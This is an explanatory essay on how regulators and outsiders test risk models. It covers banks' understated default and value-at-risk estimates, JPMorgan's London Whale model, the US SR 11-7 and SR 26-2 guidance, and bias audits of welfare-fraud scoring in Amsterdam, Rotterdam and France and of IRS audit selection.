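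required capital = 8% × risk weight × loan amount.

The international Basel rules of 1988 gave all ordinary company loans a risk weight of 100%, which required banks to hold €8 of capital for every €100 lent. Banks could therefore make riskier loans at higher interest without needing more capital. The Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, let a bank calculate the risk weight from its own model's estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year.

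Low default estimates save a bank money by reducing the capital it must hold. With standard values for the other inputs, an estimated default probability of 0.38% gives a risk weight of 65%, so the bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. An estimate of 0.54% gives a risk weight of 76% and a requirement of €6.09. On €10 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the requirement by about €90 million. The risk weight rises fastest when estimates are very low, so cutting a very low estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves more capital than cutting a high one by the same amount.

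A bank also uses default estimates to decide what interest to charge. It wants accurate estimates for this purpose because errors cost it money, but when it uses the same estimates for the other purpose, an error in one direction saves it money.

### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether this incentive affected the estimates. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had adopted the model-based rules, mostly the largest banks.

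Those 45 banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each. During the transition, a bank estimated default risk for all its company loans, but the estimates affected its capital only for the portfolios it had already moved. The portfolios it had not yet moved serve as a comparison group.

| | Estimate sets the capital | Estimate does not affect the capital |
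|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average default estimate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates used to set capital requirements were too low in all five years, including those when the German economy was recovering. The other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The borrowers in the two groups might have differed, so Behn and colleagues also compared different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, where one bank had moved its loan to the new rules and another had not. Both banks were estimating the same risk of default, because a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. The estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, using the higher estimate would require the bank to hold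 12.5% to 17.5% more capital.

The gap was widest where banks gained most from it. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by estimated probability of default, then recalculated the capital requirement using the actual default rate.

| Default estimate | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, from estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
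|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, or 76% more than they had to hold. About €24 billion of that was for the loans that looked safest. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower estimates for the same company than well-capitalised banks did. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income.

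All these models had passed a formal review. To get approval, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. It then had to validate the model every year. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest. But a ranking test such as the AUC can't detect estimates that are all too low, because cutting every estimate by a quarter reduces the capital the bank must hold without changing the ranking.

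### Other explanations for the gap

Behn and colleagues think the banks used their discretion to lower their capital requirements. However, they do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider several other explanations.

The problem was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Banks also did not cut their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Both findings count against the explanation that banks put forward their most optimistic models first, since that should have affected existing loans as much as new ones. A model may instead have been sound when the supervisor approved it and become less accurate as the bank used it on new business. For example, loan officers could have stopped recording doubts about a company's managers once those doubts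 increased the capital the bank had to hold.

Competition could produce a similar pattern without any bank deliberately lowering its estimates. Suppose a company's true default risk is 2% and three banks estimate it at 1%, 2% and 3%. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the cheapest loan and will probably make it, so the register records only the 1%. The banks' estimates are right on average, but the estimates for loans actually made are too low. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but point out that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. A bank that believed a borrower was safe would have had little reason to charge more. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the default counts, because the researchers had to work them out from companies' accounts and could do so for only 11,759 records.

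The approval process itself might have caused the problem by stopping banks from updating their models. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. Some banks used rules that let them estimate the size of losses as well as the chance of default, and on average their loans had lower risk weights but higher losses. This comparison does not rule out the explanation, because it uses simple averages and the sample was too small for the stricter tests.

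Whether the banks acted deliberately matters more for the remedy than for the capital shortfall. A reviewer who suspected the effect of competition would test the model separately on newly won customers, but would have to read the loan files if the suspicion was that loan officers were leaving out bad news.

The researchers had advantages over the supervisors, who examined one model at a time and did not see interest rates. Suppose a portfolio has 500 loans, an average default estimate of 1.8% and a true default rate of 2.6%. The bank expects 9 defaults and gets 13. Even if the estimate were right, there would be 13 or more defaults by chance about one year in eight, so a supervisor could hardly reject the model on that evidence. Across all 237,985 records, the same gap amounts to about 1,900 extra defaults, far too many to be explained by chance.

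### The European Central Bank's inspections

In 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB), which by then supervised many of the German banks in the study, began examining these models much more closely in its Targeted Review of Internal Models. The review involved about 200 on-site inspections and around 100 staff. According to the ECB's final report in April 2021, inspectors made more than 5,800 findings at 65 banks. The resulting decisions raised risk-weighted assets, the sum of each loan multiplied by its risk weight, by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total covered by the inspected models.

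For a bank whose capital was 15% of its risk-weighted assets, a 12% rise in those assets would reduce the ratio to 13.4%. This rise and the 76% shortfall in the German study measure different things. The German figure is based on actual defaults on unsecured company loans between 2008 and 2012, while the inspectors were checking whether models followed the rules. The number of findings is hard to interpret because some concerned the estimates and others the paperwork. The change in risk-weighted assets is more informative because it shows that reviewers who had access to the models and could impose corrections found significant errors, which on balance had favoured the banks.

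Regulators have also limited how much a low estimate can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Under the revised Basel rules of 2017, a bank may not use a default estimate below a set minimum, and its models may not bring its total requirement too far below what the standard risk weights would give. These limits work even if nobody detects a bad model, but they also reduce the reward for lending to companies that really are very safe.

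### Trading losses that exceed the forecast

Banks get faster feedback on the risk of the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. They measure this risk with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. At the 99% level, losses should exceed it on one trading day in a hundred. Such a day is called an exception, and a correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions on average in a quarter of 63 trading days.

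Regulators also used these figures to set capital requirements, multiplying a bank's ten-day value-at-risk by at least three. To discourage low figures, they counted exceptions over the past year. A bank with four or fewer was in the green zone, and its multiplier stayed at three. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose and supervisors asked more questions. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier was four.

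Even the highest multiplier may be too small a penalty. Suppose a bank's true ten-day value-at-risk is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million in capital. If it reports $70 million, it holds $210 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will then have about 13 exceptions a year, which puts it in the red zone and raises the multiplier to four. But four times $70 million is only $280 million, so the bank still holds less capital than it should unless the supervisor also makes it change the model.

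Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected value-at-risk figures and exceptions for large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Over 497 bank-quarters, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that a correct model would produce. The average was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. A reviewer who looked only at the overall average would therefore have passed models that overstated risk in calm years and understated it when the capital was most needed.

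A market crash could explain that pattern by itself, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own record. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, which is more than twice the average number. A bank's appetite for risk should not affect the count, because losses at any bank should exceed an honest forecast one day in a hundred.

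The main rival explanation is that some banks had worse models, which failed in the crisis just as those banks were losing capital. To test it, Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions wants to avoid a fifth, but a bank that has just crossed the line has already incurred much of the penalty and has less reason to be careful. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. A model's quality is unlikely to change so sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth. The test is less conclusive than an experiment, because a run of bad days can push a bank over the line and continue into the next quarter. However, further tests that allowed for past exceptions gave similar results.

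A bank can report less risk without breaking any rule because it chooses how to simulate losses and how many years of data to use. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand and found that banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. A validator who checked only whether each method was acceptable would approve all of them and miss this pattern, which appears only when many banks are compared.

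### The London Whale: how JPMorgan approved a bad model

In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its value-at-risk limit because of a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. One of its traders later became known as the London Whale. At the end of the month the bank approved a new value-at-risk model that the office had been preparing. The office's reported risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This put the office back within its limit, although the traders had sold nothing.

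JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, described how the bank had come to approve the model. A separate Model Review Group checked the bank's new models. The investment office pressed the group to hurry, and the group did only limited back-testing (comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened). The group knew that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. It approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office never finished doing so.

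One of the spreadsheets measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave 2/10, or 20%, instead of 2/5, or 40%. This mistake halved the measured movements and so made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

The traders kept adding to their positions, and JPMorgan returned to the old model in May. The bank lost about $6.2 billion. The model did not determine the trades, and the bank also failed to act on other warnings, so nobody can say how much of the loss a correct model would have prevented. But changing models had removed a warning that the old model was already giving. The bank had a review group outside the trading office, as good practice requires, but that group gave way to the people whose model it was reviewing.

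### Lenders that measure the wrong thing

Capital models are unusual because a supervisor compares their forecasts with outcomes. Lenders usually choose their own measure of success for loan decisions, and it may be a poor proxy for their goal.

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues used records from a British high-cost lender to test whether its loan officers treated different groups of applicants alike. The company assigned applications to officers more or less at random, and some officers were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore estimate the profit on borderline applicants, those whom a lenient officer would approve and a strict one would refuse. If officers treated two groups alike, borderline applicants from both should be equally profitable.

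Among borderline applicants, immigrants and older people brought in more long-run profit, the company's preferred measure, than others did. Loan officers had been too strict with them, which cost the company money. The difference disappeared under the short-run measure the company used to judge its officers. If two customers each bring in £20 on a first loan, but one later takes out three more loans and repays them all, the officer gets the same credit for both, although the repeat customer is worth far more to the company.

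People made these decisions, but software trained on the short-run measure would make the same mistake and still score well on that measure. The researchers calculated that a machine-learning rule predicting long-run profit would have raised profits and removed the bias. Their evidence comes from one lender, and profit is the lender's goal. A customer who keeps returning for expensive loans may be very profitable for the lender but worse off.

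In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had not tested its underwriting models for unfair differences between groups. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023, a separate fixed rule rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

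Comparing predictions with repayments might not have revealed the first problem. Applicants from a college with many past defaults may default slightly more often, so the college figure could make a model more accurate while counting against people who would have repaid. Testers have to compare approval rates and loan terms across groups to see this. The settlement requires Earnest to run these tests and keep written controls on its models. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing and no court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement is evidence of what a state regulator expects, but not of how many applicants lost out.

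### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

Nine months before JPMorgan approved its new model, US bank regulators had set out how to catch many of these faults. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance in April 2011, known as SR 11-7. It centred on "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who can get a model changed, which it said depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should have no stake in the result, and their pay should reflect the quality of their reviews. They need to understand both the mathematics and the business, and they need enough authority to restrict a model's use. JPMorgan's reviewers seem to have lacked influence most.

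The guidance warned against relying on a model's users to report problems. Users, such as an investment office whose risk figure has just halved, are less likely to question a result that favours them. They may also think a model is safe simply because its results look good for the bank.

A full validation had three parts. The first was conceptual soundness, which meant examining the model's theory, assumptions and data, and the evidence for each choice. A reviewer might change the inputs slightly to see whether the output moved by a sensible amount. This test could have revealed that JPMorgan's spreadsheet registered a 40% move as 20%.

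The next step, ongoing monitoring, covered the code, the data feeds and the cases in which staff overrode the model. If overrides were frequent, or regularly gave better results than the model, the model probably needed rebuilding. Banks were specifically warned about spreadsheets that staff had built themselves. They were also to compare the model with alternatives, though a close match did not prove the model right, since the alternatives could be wrong too.

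The last part was outcomes analysis, the comparison of outputs with what later happened. One form of it, back-testing, had to use data from a period that was not used to build the model. Under the guidance, a test on data held back during development was not a substitute. Such data usually come from the same years as the rest, so a model built on data from a boom could pass without being tested on a recession. Where a forecast would take years to check, the bank was expected to watch for early signs, such as missed payments in the first months.

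Banks had to validate models they bought as well as those they built, and they needed a plan in case a vendor withdrew its model. The vendor was supposed to provide evidence of how it had developed and tested the model and explain where it might fail. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could still vary the inputs, compare the model with others and check its predictions against what happened to the bank's own customers. The benefits agency with the secret fraud tool could have run most of these checks.

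### What changed in April 2026

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the same parts of validation, and still calls for banks to validate what they buy. It mainly changes which banks and systems are covered and how firmly the guidance applies.

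| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with less expected of small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| A bank that does not follow it | No promise to withhold criticism | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Fixed rules and simple arithmetic | No specific exclusion | Excluded, unless statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind them |
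| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Despite the promise not to criticise, supervisors may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A bank can therefore skip a validation without consequence, but may face supervisory action if the model then does serious damage. This would have been a weak deterrent for the German banks, because low default estimates do no visible harm until a crisis.

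Simple arithmetic such as the benefits agency's one-twelfth rule arguably counted as a model under the 2011 definition, which covered mathematical techniques that turn data into estimates, but it no longer does. Earnest's rule on immigration status would probably have fallen outside both definitions, because it produced a refusal rather than an estimate. The regulators added a footnote to both versions of the guidance saying that banks should still have controls for tools it does not cover.

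The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, because both are new and changing quickly. Other machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applications, remain covered.

The agencies also narrowed the harm that banks should look for. In 2011 they defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, and in 2026 they changed this to "adverse financial consequences". Neither definition gives validators much reason to measure how wrongful refusals harm applicants. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Fair-lending law still applies to these models, but a bank could follow SR 26-2 closely without ever running the comparison that Massachusetts now requires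 of Earnest.

### The case for flexibility, and the reply

The regulators argue that one set of practices does not suit every bank. The same model may be harmless at a bank that uses it for a small portfolio and dangerous at one that uses it for most of its lending. A small bank that validates every minor model each year has less time for the few that could make it fail. In a July 2026 speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*, American Banker). Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, maintains in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely.

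Critics reply that the guidance omits the areas where banks most need help. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that it leaves bankers to work out the risks of AI agents for themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that banks remain responsible for those risks even without guidance. Others object that supervisors are putting less pressure on banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, though her request went beyond SR 26-2.

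The bank studies partly support both sides. Approval and yearly validation did not stop German banks from understating risk, and a separate review group did not prevent the failure at JPMorgan, so the regulators have reason to doubt that more procedure produces better models. But in both cases the bank benefited from a low risk estimate. Flexibility poses little risk where a model's errors lose the bank money, and more where they save it capital or harm its customers. The guidance ranks models by their importance to the bank, with no separate criterion for who gains if they are wrong.

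Supervisors are still asking banks about AI. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that examiners were raising it in routine examinations by June 2026. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Those questions are more about security and control than about whether a system's decisions are right.

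In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". In July *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. Such a request asks banks and the public for comments and imposes no duties, so any new standard would come later.

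## Re-analysis with the institution's own records: welfare, tax and health care

The economists who compared German banks' default estimates with actual defaults could use the central bank's register of large loans. Welfare offices, tax agencies and hospitals have no equivalent, so an outsider checking one of their systems needs the institution's own model, its records, or both. The outsider can then recalculate the errors for each group of people and compare the decisions with both the institution's goal and the quantity the system predicts.

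| What outsiders obtain | What they can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | How each trait raises or lowers a score | How often the score is wrong about real people |
| Decisions and outcomes | Error rates for each group | Which part of the model causes the errors |
| Both | Error rates, their causes, and whether another design would do better | Anything the institution never recorded, or recorded wrongly |

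### Amsterdam's plan for a fair fraud check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to do the caseworker's first review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

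The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that re-analysed the system, points out two weaknesses in these data in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

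Before anyone tested the plan on live applications, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all reviewed and approved it. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, also reviewed the plan but did not approve it. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

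### The test before the pilot

The city then ran a test that few owners run. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It also measured its own caseworkers' errors for comparison with the model.

Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents and code in January 2023 and, to its surprise, received them at once. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests on its own computers and returned the totals.

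The first model was biased against migrants and men. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

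Which group comes off worse in such comparisons again depends on the denominator. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Which group fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not be flagged (the false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
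| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely than Dutch ones to face an investigation. But the model's flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants.

The measures conflict because the records counted a larger share of one group as worth investigating. The published rates imply that this share was 47% for the Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. As with the benefits tool, precision rises with that share.

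Suppose a developer adjusted the model so that, in both groups, it flagged 50% of the people worth investigating and 30% of the honest applicants. Honest applicants would face the same risk of a false flag whatever their nationality. But precision would be 60% for Dutch applicants and 71% for non-Dutch applicants, and the model would wrongly flag 16% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of all non-Dutch applicants.

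When the groups really differ, an imperfect model can't eliminate bias by every definition, but a more accurate model can reduce bias by several definitions at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The 47% and 60% may not reflect a real difference between the groups, because they come from the judgements of the city's own staff.

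The city decided to equalise the second measure in the table, wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A tester can calculate this measure without investigating the applications that the model let through. But it can hide a serious injustice. If 90% of a group's applications had errors and the model flagged all of the honest 10%, the measure would be only 10%, even though every honest person in the group would be investigated.

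### Reweighting the data, then a live pilot

The city tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose a file holds 500 Western applicants, of whom 200 are worth investigating, and 500 non-Western applicants, of whom 300 are. If each Western case worth investigating gets a weight of 1.25 and each such non-Western case a weight of 0.83, both groups count as 250. The developer then reverses the weights for the remaining cases. In the weighted file, nationality is no longer correlated with being worth investigating, so a model is less likely to pick up features that stand in for nationality.

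On the old applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting widened the gap in the last row of the table. The city had not checked the results for parents. The original model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that difference too. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off.

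The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model over a few months in mid-2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and those investigations were hardly any more likely to find a real problem.

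A threshold set on unrepresentative data probably explains the extra investigations. If 7% of live applicants had deserved an investigation and the original model had kept its published error rates for Dutch people, it would have flagged 27% of applicants, and about one in nine of those flags would have been correct. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but the reversal in bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference between the sexes would mean it wrongly flagged about 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men. With 1,600 applicants, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

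The published accounts also differ on what the pilot compared. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications. If the model did replace the screening, the city could compare it only with caseworkers' earlier performance on different applications.

### The decision to stop

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later said that he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

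The approvals all came before the live pilot, and none of them could have shown how the model would behave on new applicants. The pilot could test this because the city had decided beforehand what to measure and was willing to act on a bad result. In that respect Amsterdam did better than most of the institutions examined in the official inquiries.

The city's decisions were still unfair after it stopped the model, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

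The public record is also out of date. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government list of official algorithms, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still contains the claims that the model picks out applications better than a staff member and treats most groups more equally than the existing process. Officials last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had contradicted both claims.

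### Rotterdam: a model nobody had tested for bias

Rotterdam had used a similar model for several years without such tests. The consultancy Accenture built it to rank people already on welfare by their risk of fraud. It processed 315 variables, according to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that from 2018 the city had automatically put thousands of people with high scores under investigation, and that hundreds had lost their benefits. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

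Reporters from Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, rebuilt the system and varied the details of the people they scored. According to their account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised the score. The reporters concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was inaccurate.

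The experiment shows what the city was using to rank people, and the city would have to justify raising someone's score for speaking poor Dutch even if that trait did predict errors. A higher score for one group does not by itself show that the model is wrong about that group more often. A tester would also need to know how the investigations of those people ended, and the old investigations may have had the same bias as the model.

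Van Schie and colleagues think a reviewer could have seen the danger before the launch by reading the list of variables, which included language courses, neighbourhood and past partners. They worked from a public letter by a city official and did not need the model. This takes much less work than a reconstruction, but a list doesn't show how much each variable affects the result, or in which direction.

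Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city did not use it again. Van Schie and colleagues date the formal end of risk scoring to 2023, after the reporters published their findings and the city held an internal investigation.

### France: a new model trained on random checks

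France's national family-benefits agency, CNAF, also confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The agency's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Each month the model scores every household's risk of a large overpayment, and staff use the ranking to choose whom to check. Lighthouse asked about the version from 2018.

CNAF has since replaced it. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the new model, which the agency designed in consultation with an ethics committee and has used since January. CNAF trained it on data from 12,000 households chosen at random for a full check in 2022 and 2023. The training data therefore resemble the people the model will score, which avoids one of Amsterdam's problems. About 18% of the sample had the kind of overpayment the model is designed to detect.

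The agency removed nationality, gender and address before choosing the variables, and published the code and an odds ratio for each variable. An odds ratio is the number by which a trait multiplies the odds of being in the target group, other things being equal. In the part of the model that covers earlier periods, receiving more than €250 a month from an in-work benefit has an odds ratio of 2.7. For example, it would raise a household's risk from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 23% (odds of 2.7 to 9). An income of at least twice the minimum wage halves the odds.

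The new model has not ended the dispute. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, and ten more have joined them, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, the digital-rights group leading the case. In January the group expected a hearing that spring. The national ombudsperson had also told the court that the algorithm discriminates.

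The claimants' best evidence is CNAF's own study. In October 2025 the agency's statisticians compared the households with the top 5% of scores with all recipients. *Mémoire en observations*, by the claimants' lawyer Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), lists groups over-represented at the top under both the old model and the new one, including single parents (especially women), households with an unemployed adult, and households in which the claimant or partner has a non-EU nationality. The model does not use nationality, so other variables must account for part of the difference.

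CNAF told the court that its study was not reliable or significant. The claimants reply that the study covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result. They add that checks prompted by the model reach only about 1.9% of households, nearly all of them in the top 5%. The claimants have the stronger argument about over-representation. But a group can be over-represented because it does receive more overpayments, and CNAF defends its use of income and benefit variables by saying that most of the benefits depend on income.

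Error rates for each group would help to settle this, and CNAF is unusually well placed to calculate them because it checks 6,000 random households every year. It could score a sample from a new year, which the model was not trained on, and count the households in each group that rank near the top of the list but have no large overpayment. CNAF plans to monitor which groups staff check and to compare the model's results with those of random selection.

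The old model, which was in use when the organisations sued, is harder to examine. In late January 2026 the organisations were still asking CNAF for it.

CNAF's stated purpose is to pay everyone the right amount, but it designed the model to detect only overpayments of at least €600 that last six months or more. The model leaves out underpayments, although a quarter of the money that checks correct goes back to recipients. CNAF argues that underpayments mostly resolve themselves, and estimates that only 10% remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. That is a reasonable ground for giving priority to overpayments, but it means that a high score identifies a household likely to owe money. A tester who measured only how well the model finds overpayments would therefore not examine whether CNAF corrects underpayments, which is also part of its purpose.

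### US tax audits: which errors to look for

A study of US tax audits shows how much such a choice can matter. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, first circulated in January 2023, Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues used confidential Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records to examine about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and some 780,000 audits. Two of the researchers worked at the US Treasury, which oversees the IRS.

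The IRS does not ask about race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. They then estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first method counts someone with a 60% probability as 0.6 of a Black taxpayer and 0.4 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups and tends to understate the gap. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black and compares the line's values at 0 and 1. It tends to overstate the gap if people of all races in mostly Black neighbourhoods face more audits. Under conditions that the researchers tested on voter records with self-reported race, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

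"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Among those claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers much more often than others, so the gap was not mainly due to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often.

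To find out why, the researchers needed to know which returns were wrong, including those the IRS would not normally have audited. They used data from a research programme in which the agency audits a random sample of returns. They then built their own models for selecting credit claims, each with a different target.

Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 30% chance of a $10,000 error. A model designed to avoid fruitless audits will rank the first higher. A model designed to find the most unpaid tax will rank the second higher, because its expected amount is $3,000 instead of $450. Elzayn and colleagues found that selecting returns by the amount of unpaid tax would not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Their rate tended to rise when the selection method aimed to avoid fruitless audits, targeted wrongly paid credits instead of all under-reported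 tax, or limited audits of complicated returns, such as those with business income.

The IRS had reasons for its approach. It can check a simple credit claim by post, while an audit of a small business needs a more experienced examiner. Federal law also puts pressure on agencies to reduce improper payments, which include wrongly paid credits but not most undeclared income. But neither reason makes a low rate of fruitless audits a good measure of success if the goal is to collect the tax people owe, and a validator who used that measure would have approved the system.

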